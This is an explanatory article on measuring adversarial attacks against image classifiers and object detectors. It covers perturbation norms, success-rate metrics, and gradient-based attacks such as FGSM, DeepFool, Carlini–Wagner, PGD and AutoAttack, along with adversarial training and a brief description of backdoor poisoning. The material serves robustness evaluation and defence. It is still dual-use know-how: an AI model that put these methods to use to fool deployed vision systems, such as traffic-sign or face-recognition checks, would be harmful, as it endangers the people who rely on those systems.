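# Measuring the effort and damage of adversarial attacks on image classifiers and object detectors

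## What do attack effort and damage mean for a vision model?

An adversarial attack on a vision model is an attempt to make the model err, either by altering the images it receives or by tampering with the data it learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the modern work to 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such image alterations. An attack is judged by its effort, meaning the resources the attacker needs to mount it, and its damage, meaning the harm it does to the model's answers or to the product built around the model. Published evaluations measure both in several units that cannot be converted into one another.

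### What the models output

An image classifier assigns one label to the whole picture. It computes a score for each of its classes (such as cat, lorry or stop sign) and outputs the class with the highest score.

An object detector also locates objects. For each one, it outputs a class label and a bounding box, a rectangle with a position, height and width (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, 2024). Many detectors add a confidence, the estimated probability of the class, and an objectness score for whether the box contains any object. This gives an attacker more outputs to target. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there, and other attacks change a box's label without changing the box.

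### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, while a person would still judge it correctly. If a vandal paints a stop sign grey all over and people can no longer recognize it, the sign is not an adversarial example, even though the model also fails to report it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if it is within some small distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. The definition relies on ε being too small for the change to alter the true class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label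 the attacker chose.

The above describes an evasion attack, which alters the input to a finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger during training, usually by altering the training data, so that the model later misreads any input that carries the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. The hard part of the attack therefore comes before the model is deployed.

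Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how to change each pixel to push the model towards an error. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may include scores or just the final label. In a transfer attack, someone without access to the internals builds the attack on a substitute model, called the surrogate, and then uses it on the target.

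Most laboratory evaluations assume the white-box case, which favours the attacker by granting full knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge also survives one with less, while the reverse does not hold. But *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) rates white-box attacks as generally impractical, because getting full knowledge of somebody else's model would take an unreasonable amount of resources. Both positions can be right, because a white-box test measures how much damage an attack could do, but not whether anyone would go to the effort of carrying it out.

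Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence evaluation very limited in use if it doesn't include adaptive attacks.

### Counting the effort

Researchers were measuring attack effort before they studied attacks on neural networks. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a spammer a cost function that scores each departure from the email he would ideally send, and defines a filter's minimal adversarial cost as the lowest score at which a message gets through. The paper counts queries to the filter separately and shows that an attacker can make fewer queries by changing more words. Against one filter, an attacker with a 23,000-word dictionary needed a median of 23 changed words and 261,000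 queries, while an attacker with only 1,000 common words needed 34 changed words but about 25,000 queries.

Work on vision models uses a longer list of units.

| Unit | What the evaluator counts | Cost to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Distance between the original and the altered image | Not in itself; it stands for how noticeable the attack is |
| Passes | Forward or backward computations through a model whose internals the attacker has | Yes, in computing power |
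| Seconds | Time to produce one altered image | Yes, and decisive against live video |
| Queries | Requests to a model whose internals are hidden | Yes, in fees, time and risk of discovery |
| Money | Hardware, data, printing, access fees | Yes |
| Expert hours | Skilled work to study the target and design the attack | Yes, often before the first altered image exists |
| Physical access | Getting to the object, or into the camera's view | Yes, with the risk of getting caught |

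Size of change is by far the most common of these. Evaluators measure it with a norm, a rule that turns all the pixel changes into one number. Suppose two pixels in a grey image change, one by 3 brightness levels and the other by 4. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels and gives 2. The L1 norm adds up the changes and gives 7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the evaluator allows, measured in the chosen norm. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every pixel, provided that none changes by more than 8 levels on the 255-level brightness scale.

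On a computer, a large change to an image is no harder to make than a small one, and it usually makes the attacker's job easier. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) explains that researchers limit the change to keep the altered image visually indistinguishable from the original. The limit, ε, is therefore a proxy for the chance that a person notices. It means little where no person looks at the image or where a visible oddity raises no suspicion. An adversarial patch misleads a model with a visible printed or pasted pattern, so the attacker makes no attempt to hide the change.

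Evidence from real criminals supports this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything, and these changes would often be large when measured by a norm.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly. They defend using them on the grounds that the budgets are well defined and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That argument supports using a norm test to expose a weak model, but not concluding that a model is safe because it passed.

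The other rows of the table are also forms of effort, but evaluations report them less often. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) argues that an attack that takes days to compute is of little use in a real-time setting. It proposes a budget that includes computing time, which standard evaluations in effect ignore, weighted according to the attacker.

Attacks on detectors vary widely in computing time. In figures that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two methods took at most 0.05 seconds per image, while four others took from one minute to more than ten. Traffic monitoring needs at least ten frames a second, so an attacker who must compute a new alteration for each frame has at most a tenth of a second to do so, and only the two fast methods meet that limit.

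The word "query" can confuse readers because it has two meanings. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the total number of forward and backward passes through a model that the attacker fully knows. In black-box work, it means a request to someone else's hidden model. Four thousand passes are a little work for the attacker's own graphics card, but four thousand requests may cost money, and they leave a record that could expose the attacker.

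Attackers need money and expertise before they start. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) divides the attacker's spending into initial costs (finding out about the target, acquiring data, training a surrogate, hardware, skilled people) and ongoing costs (computation, and perhaps a fee per prediction). The attacker pays some of the initial costs even if the attack never happens. A per-image figure leaves out all the initial costs. They hardly matter when spread over a million fraudulent uploads, but they may be nearly the whole cost for someone who wants to fool one camera once.

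### Counting the damage

For a classifier, damage can be calculated from three counts: the number of test images N, the number M that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and the number K of those that it still classifies correctly afterwards. Clean accuracy is M/N. Robust accuracy is K/N under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is normally (M − K)/M, which excludes images that the model already misclassified because the attack didn't cause those errors.

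Suppose that N = 1,000, M = 940 and K = 400. Clean accuracy is 94%, robust accuracy is 40%, the drop is 54 percentage points, and the attack success rate is 540/940, or 57.4%. A paper can truthfully report any of the last three figures. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives 42.6%, which differs from robust accuracy because it covers only the 940 images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide for people who test vision models, calls this figure "adversarial performance".

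The choice of figure matters more when somebody compares two models. Put a weaker one, B, next to the model just described.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack (of 1,000) | 940 | 600 |
| Correct after the attack | 400 | 400 |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Drop | 54 points | 20 points |
| Attack success rate | 57.4% | 33.3% |

The two models have the same robust accuracy, but B looks much more robust when measured by attack success rate or accuracy drop. This is because B gets 400 images wrong before any attack, leaving fewer correct predictions for an attack to change. Readers therefore need the clean accuracy to interpret a low success rate or a small drop.

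Published work uses both denominators side by side. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) tested its models on 1,000 images, and one undefended model classified 90.8% of them correctly. That model's accuracy under attack is a share of all 1,000 images, while the success rate of an untargeted attack is a share of the 908 it classified correctly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the number of correctly classified images for untargeted attacks but by the total number of images for targeted ones. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers do not require the model to have classified the original image correctly.

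Detectors need another measure, since a detection can be partly right. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and one is shifted sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.75.

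Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for a detector, builds on this. It combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Nguyen and colleagues warn that papers define mAP differently; they average it over several IoU thresholds. A fall in mAP means little unless the paper states which threshold or thresholds it used.

System-level success is a different kind of damage, in which the attack changes what the whole product does and not only what its vision model outputs. A car whose detector misses a sign in three frames and finds it in the fourth may still stop in time. Conversely, a crude attack can cause a large financial loss, which model accuracy does not measure. Vassilev and colleagues report that, according to US federal prosecutors, a man from New Jersey wore various wigs to get past the face recognition of the identity service ID.me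 and had fake driving licences verified, as part of a 2.5 million dollar unemployment fraud.

### Why neither number stands alone

Any classifier will fail if the attacker can change the image without limit, because he can replace it with a different picture. If the budget, meaning the amount of change allowed, is zero, an evasion attack does no damage. A robust accuracy of 40% therefore can't be interpreted without the budget, since it could describe an excellent model tested with a large budget or a poor model tested with a small one.

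The attacker's computation also matters. Dong and colleagues give the example of two defences whose accuracy an attack reduces to zero, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. Their worst-case accuracy is the same, but the second resisted that attack longer. If the test had stopped at 10 iterations, the second defence would still have seemed to work. This is why *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, treats the accuracy measured under any attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

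The simplest way to show effort and damage together is the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. For each test image there is some smallest change that makes the model err. The height of the curve at budget ε is the share of images for which that smallest change is larger than ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of images whose smallest misleading change exceeds ε) / N

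The curve starts at the clean accuracy, 94% for model A, because an image that the model already gets wrong needs no change. It falls as the budget grows, and the 40% is a single point on it. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they give the whole curve without a separate run for each budget, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out.

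A single point on the curve can mislead because two models' curves can cross. One model may hold up better against tiny changes but collapse sooner as the budget grows, so which model looks more robust depends on which budget the evaluator chose. This happens with real defences. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L∞ budget away from the customary value on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, all ten models they compared shifted by at least two places in the ranking.

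However, the curve's horizontal axis shows only the size of the change, which is the one measure of effort that isn't a resource the attacker spends. The curve doesn't show how much computation the attack used. If the attack is weak, it misses the smallest changes that fool the model, and the whole curve is too high. Dong and colleagues therefore also plot accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. Neither curve shows money, expert hours or physical access.

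## How small a change makes an image classifier fail?

A change of one to three brightness levels per pixel is usually enough to make an undefended deep network misclassify a colour photograph. Researchers reached that figure between 2013 and 2016, with attacks that found smaller and smaller changes. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact smallest change that causes an error, so no search is needed.

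### The linear case

A linear classifier with two labels computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

and picks one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Here x is the list of input values, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), w holds one weight for each value, w·x is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. The size of the score, |w·x + b|, is the margin. An attacker who adds a change δ to the image adds w·δ to the score, and the classifier is on the point of changing its answer when w·δ cancels the margin.

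Suppose first that the L2 norm measures the change. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of w·δ to ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and the attacker reaches this limit only by changing each value in proportion to its weight. Therefore

smallest L2 change = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

This is the straight-line distance from the image to the boundary between the two labels.

Under the L∞ norm the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight. The contributions add up to ε‖w‖₁, so

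smallest L∞ change = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 input values, while a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528.

| | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the weights | 30.7 | 1,505 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 0.554 | 3.88 |
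| Smallest L∞ change | 0.0163, or 4.2/255 | 0.00033, or 0.085/255 |
| Smallest L2 change | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The larger picture has 49 times as many values, so the L∞ change is 49 times smaller, while the L2 change is only seven times smaller (the square root of 49).

The direction of the change matters too. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 4.2/255 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.009 instead of the required 0.5. Random noise can therefore have almost no effect on a classifier that fails under a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

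In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that adversarial examples work because many changes, each too small to matter alone, can add up to a large change in the score. They tested this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction for the model.

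An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so a change of 0.085 of a level is lost when the image is saved. The attacker can avoid this by changing fewer values by a larger amount. In the example, changing 12,750 of the 150,528 values by one full level is enough.

However, the example holds the margin and the weights fixed while the picture grows, and the result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that each pixel of the small picture becomes a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels, each with the original pixel's weight. The sum w·x is now 49 times as large. If b is also multiplied by 49, so is the margin, and the smallest L∞ change is still 4.2/255. A large number of inputs is therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. Fragility depends on the ratio of the margin to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the formula doesn't give the ratio that training will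 produce.

### Measuring deep networks, 2013 to 2016

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the first measurements on deep networks. For each image they chose a wrong label and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for the smallest L2 change that produced it. They reported the size of each change as a distortion, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of input values. This gives a typical change per value.

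On AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, the distortion averaged 0.0065, or 1.7 brightness levels, over 64 images. On MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or 15 to 17 levels, reduced the accuracy of two ordinary neural networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors in either network.

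These distances depend on how well the search for the smallest change worked. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the MNIST measurement on a network with the same layer sizes and got a mean of 0.089 over 900 examples, about a third more than the original 0.065. On ImageNet, with a different network (VGG16), it got 0.0107 over 112 examples. The attack was nominally the same in each case. The MNIST gap could come from how the networks were trained or how well the search ran, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

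Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient gives, for each input value, the direction and rate at which the model's error grows. The attacker keeps only the direction and moves every value by ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

For a linear model, this method is exactly the best L∞ attack derived above. For a deep network, it treats the network as if it were linear near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the change and counted the errors, rather than looking for the smallest change for each image. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a deep maxout network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They defend this large change on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10 the error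 rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but they had rescaled the images first, so this 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range. On ImageNet they changed GoogLeNet's answer for an example picture by moving each value by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) returns to the search for the smallest change, using the linear formula. The method approximates the network by a linear classifier around the image, uses the formula to step to the nearest boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The paper reports the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the image, averaged over the test set, and compares DeepFool with the two earlier methods.

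| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 100% (0.02 s) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 12% (0.18 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.8 s) | 4.7% (0.08 s) | no figure |

The times are per image, measured on a laptop for the first two rows and on a graphics card for the third. DeepFool found changes as small as or smaller than those from the slow search, and it was much faster.

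The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair. For that column, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so most images were changed more than they needed to be. The method also spreads its change evenly across the pixels, which suits the L∞ norm, but the table measures L2. A later test corrected both problems by searching for the smallest ε for each image and measuring in L∞. On ImageNet, with any wrong label accepted, the fast gradient sign method then matched the best attack available, to the precision reported.

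That test comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They built a separate attack for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. Each attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that drops to zero once the target label has the highest score, and it tunes the balance between the two for every image. The best penalty they tried gave results three times better than the worst, which was the one earlier work had used most. The table gives their averages over 1,000 images per dataset when the target was a wrong label picked at random. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

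| Dataset | L0: pixels changed | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 (2.0%) | 1.76 | 0.16, or 41 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 1,024 (1.3%) | 0.33 | 0.013, or 3.3 levels |
| ImageNet (Inception v3 network) | 410 of 89,401 (0.5%) | 0.96 | 0.006, or 1.5 levels |

If the attacker accepts whichever wrong label is easiest, the average L∞ change falls to about 2.3 levels on CIFAR-10 and 1 level on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner also write that on ImageNet they can produce any label they like by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes it by one level. Their averages fit that claim only for the easiest label, since a random target took 1.5 levels and the least likely label about 2.6.

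The fast gradient sign method did much worse when it had to make the classifier output a specific label. When that label was chosen at random, the attack succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. An evaluator who used only this attack would have concluded that making an ImageNet classifier output a chosen label is nearly impossible.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, extended DeepFool's measure of relative size to other norms and called it the "degree of change". They argue that a smaller degree of change means less effort for the attacker. But the attacks that found smaller changes took more computation. DeepFool took roughly five to ten times as long as the single-step attack, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, though none needed more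 than a few minutes per image.

Relative sizes need some care because the same change counts for more in a dark picture, which has a smaller norm, than in a bright one. Wei and colleagues' example also departs from their formula. They divide 30 altered pixels by all 784 pixels of an MNIST picture and get 0.038, but the formula divides by the picture's L0 norm, which counts only the pixels that aren't black. For a digit with 150 non-black pixels, the formula would give 0.20.

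Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, tested five networks with four attacks that are still in use: the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a multi-step gradient attack. Simpler networks sometimes resisted the attacks better than more complex ones, and the paper recommends choosing and tuning the attack for each network. A distance measured with one attack at its default settings therefore depends on the attack as much as on the model.

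### How far the linear account reaches

Carlini and Wagner's averages offer a rough check on the linear formula. An ImageNet picture at their resolution has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. With a fixed margin and fixed weights, the L∞ change should be 87 times smaller and the L2 change about 9 times smaller. Instead, the L∞ change roughly halved, from 3.3 levels to 1.5, and the L2 change nearly tripled, from 0.33 to 0.96. This is not a controlled experiment, because the two networks differ in much else, including the number of classes. But the distance in trained networks clearly doesn't depend on the number of inputs in the way the linear formula suggests.

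Researchers also dispute whether deep networks are "too linear." Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, and that this makes the networks vulnerable. Carlini and Wagner found some support for this. On 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they followed the straight line from the original image to the adversarial example, and the score for the target label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

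*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions within which the network is exactly linear. The paper found that an image and its fast-gradient counterpart lie in different regions, whereas they would share one if the linear explanation held strictly. It also found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

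The two findings are compatible. A line made of many short straight pieces can still climb fairly steadily, which is enough for a one-step attack to work. So the linear picture explains why attacks that need little computation work and why random noise mostly fails, but not why training leaves the boundary so close to ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can at least represent a function that resists small changes. Standard training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

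### Defended models at the usual budgets

Adversarial training does ask for one. Evaluators usually compare the resulting models at an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Carlini and Wagner's averages put an upper limit on the share of images that can withstand attack on undefended models at the same budgets. On CIFAR-10 the smallest successful change averaged 2.3 levels, so at most 2.3/8 of the images, or 29%, can need more than 8 levels. For ImageNet the same calculation gives a limit of about 26% of the images that the model first got right. The true figures are probably far lower, because on CIFAR-10 even the hardest wrong label took only 4.8 levels on average.

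Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models, drawn from RobustBench and from the models' original sources. They used 1,000 images per dataset, and for one of their measurements they used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Robust accuracy (L∞) | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | ImageNet at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ceiling calculated from averages | 29% | 26% |
| Trained against L∞ changes, lowest | 51.0% (one model: 0%) | 27.7% |
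| Trained against L∞ changes, highest | 67.8% | 53.9% |

Two CIFAR-10 models share the top figure of 67.8%. With 1,000 images, chance can shift a result by about 3 points either way, so the leading ImageNet models, at 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, are effectively tied. The 30 models are a selection, so their best results are not necessarily records.

For the best CIFAR-10 models, more than half of all test images need a change of over 8 levels, as far as AutoAttack could find. For the undefended model, the average change needed was 2.3 levels, so at least half of the images needed less than 4.7. Adversarial training has therefore usefully increased the change needed, from a few levels to somewhat more than eight. The models are still not hard to fool in any everyday sense, since even the best misclassify about a third of CIFAR-10 pictures when changes are limited to 3% of the brightness range.

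Scionis and colleagues list no clean accuracies beside these figures, so a reader can't calculate an attack success rate from them.

### What the defender pays

A defender who trains on adversarial examples needs computing time to attack the training images repeatedly as the model changes. This was impractical at first. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' timings on LeNet, the L-BFGS search took more than 4 seconds per image, or over 66 hours for one pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The fast gradient sign method took 0.02 seconds per image, or 20 minutes per pass.

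Training against stronger attacks takes more computation. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image at each training step. If the defender first attacks each image with k gradient steps, the total is about k + 1 gradients, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of ordinary MNIST digits and digits altered by the fast gradient method. For the final version they also enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Its error rate on attacked digits at ε = 0.25 was 17.9%, against 89.4% without adversarial training. Two control networks, trained on digits with random noise of the same size, still failed on 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits. The gain therefore came from the direction of the changes and not simply from training on altered images.

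The 17.9% error rate is optimistic because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. When the network misclassified an image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

In this experiment, the larger network's error rate on unaltered digits fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. But MNIST is an easy task, and an older result suggests that the tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy can be much worse. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. Like adversarial training, these penalties push the decision boundary away from the images.

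| Penalty on large weights | Average smallest distortion | Error rate on unaltered test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 20% |

It took a change more than twice as large to fool the last classifier, which also made nearly three times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

Defending a model against changes in one norm also gives up some robustness in other norms. The best evidence in Scionis and colleagues' results comes from two CIFAR-10 models that share developers and an architecture (ResNet-18), one trained against L∞ changes and the other against L2 changes.

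| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Trained against L∞ | Trained against L2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget 8/255 | 57.6% | 44.1% |
| L2 budget 0.5 | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| L1 budget 12 | 5.3% | 43.1% |

The model trained against L∞ attacks leads by 13.5 points under that norm but loses most of its accuracy under L1. An L1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three colour values. Training against faint changes across the whole image gave this model very little protection against strong changes to a few pixels. The two models with the top L∞ score of 67.8% also do poorly under L1, scoring 10.3% and 11.3% at a budget of 12.

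A model can be trained against several norms at once, but this can reduce its robustness under an individual norm. One model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together scored 41.3% under L1, 58.9% under L2 and 35.5% under L∞. These scores are more balanced than those from training against a single norm, but the L∞ score is little more than half the best L∞ result. A claim that a model is robust, if based on an L∞ result, should therefore name the norm.

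### Does a norm match what people notice?

All these budgets are proxies for how visible a change is, and it is easy to construct cases where they are poor ones. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 adds faint grain to the whole picture and has an L2 norm of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white adds one bright dot and has almost the same L2 norm, 1.73. The dot is about 32 times larger than the grain in the L∞ norm but about 32 times smaller in the L1 norm.

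Norms also don't depend on where in the image the pixels change. If the same changes move from a patch of foliage to a person's forehead, all four norms stay the same.

Carlini and Wagner accept that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best. For example, they describe their L0 attacks on MNIST as visually noticeable, although these change only about 2% of the pixels on average. They say nearly all their L2 attacks, which can change every pixel, look the same as the originals. They based these judgements on example pictures, not on an experiment with viewers.

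Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. The digits became hardly readable to people, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. An adversarial change less than a tenth as large can make a classifier fail while people can still recognize the image.

Other measures of image quality might do better than norms. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli partly tested this in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, producing 22,200 altered pictures for each of two classifiers. For each altered picture, they computed the four norms and eight image-quality measures, which consider factors such as where the changes are and how blocky the result is. They also recorded whether the attack fooled the classifier and whether either of two automatic detectors flagged the picture.

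The researchers hoped to sort the attacks into groups with similar measured changes, so that a tester could run one attack from each group and skip the rest. This mostly failed. Two attacks that search along the boundary in a similar way grouped together on both classifiers. The fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version grouped clearly on one classifier and only partly on the other. Among the remaining attacks, those with similar measured changes did not reliably have similar success or detection.

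Among the sample pictures that Puccetti and colleagues list, one fast-gradient picture with an L2 change of 1.66 fooled the classifier and got past both detectors. A picture from another attack, with an L2 change of only 0.43, also fooled the classifier, but one of the detectors caught it. A third picture, with an L2 change of 1.44, fooled neither the classifier nor the detectors.

Three of the attacks fooled the classifier every time, but one detector flagged 99% of the pictures from one of them and only 10% and 8% of those from the other two. The attacks ran with very different ranges of settings, so these rates are weak evidence of which attack is stealthier in general. They do show that an attack can fool the classifier every time and still fail to evade a detector.

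Puccetti and colleagues test whether measured change predicts what machines do, using 100 very small photographs, and they call their results preliminary. No people looked at the pictures in this study. Whether a person would notice a change of 8/255 depends on the picture, the screen and how long the person looks, and a norm doesn't account for any of these.

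## How much computation does it take to find the worst case?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better search might have found misleading changes that the attack missed. A reader who doesn't know how hard the attacker searched therefore can't tell whether a high accuracy is due to a strong model or a weak search.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, cite an MNIST model with such a proof. Its true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and their attacks lowered the measured figure to 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt. But in 2020, models with such proofs could not match adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 at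 large budgets. For most models, evaluators have only the upper bound from attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box evaluations build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and uses each step to try to increase it.

1. **Gradient step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a step η in the direction that raises the loss.
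2. **Projection.** Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the valid brightness range.

With P for the projection, one iteration under the L∞ norm is

x′ = P(x + η · sign(gradient of the loss at x))

Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels and the step is 2. A pixel value that started at 100 and is now 107 moves to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. A value that started at 3 must stay between 0 and 11.

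The search can get stuck at an image where every small step lowers the loss, even though another image within the budget has a higher loss. The attacker therefore often starts from a random point within the budget, and may repeat the search from other random points. These repeats are called restarts. Each iteration takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so 100 iterations from each of five starting points require 1,000 passes.

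However, extra iterations don't always make PGD stronger. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops growing after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a large step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.

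The choice of loss made a bigger difference than the choice of step. On 43 defended models, the most successful ordinary version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, the loss used to train most models. Auto-PGD reduced this to 54.00% with the same loss, and to 48.53% with a new loss that compares the gaps between the model's highest scores. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The new loss depends on a ratio of gaps, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it.

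### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, a fixed set that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

| Attack | How it searches | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Seeks any wrong label | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with the ratio loss | Aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong labels | 9 × 100 iterations |
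| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | Seeks the smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and looks only at the scores, without gradients | 5,000 forward passes |

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 defended models had lower robust accuracy than the defences' own papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

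Much of this came from using different kinds of attack. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. Another had 79.28% under FAB but only 20.44% under Square Attack. An evaluator who used all the available computation on the wrong attack would have judged either model robust.

Much more computation can add little to an attack's strength. AutoAttack failed to improve on the reported result for only one model. Its developers had already tested that model with a variant of PGD that ran 200 iterations from each of 180 starting points, or about 72,000 passes per image. That attack reduced the model's accuracy to 52.81%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 52.84% with a small fraction of the computation.

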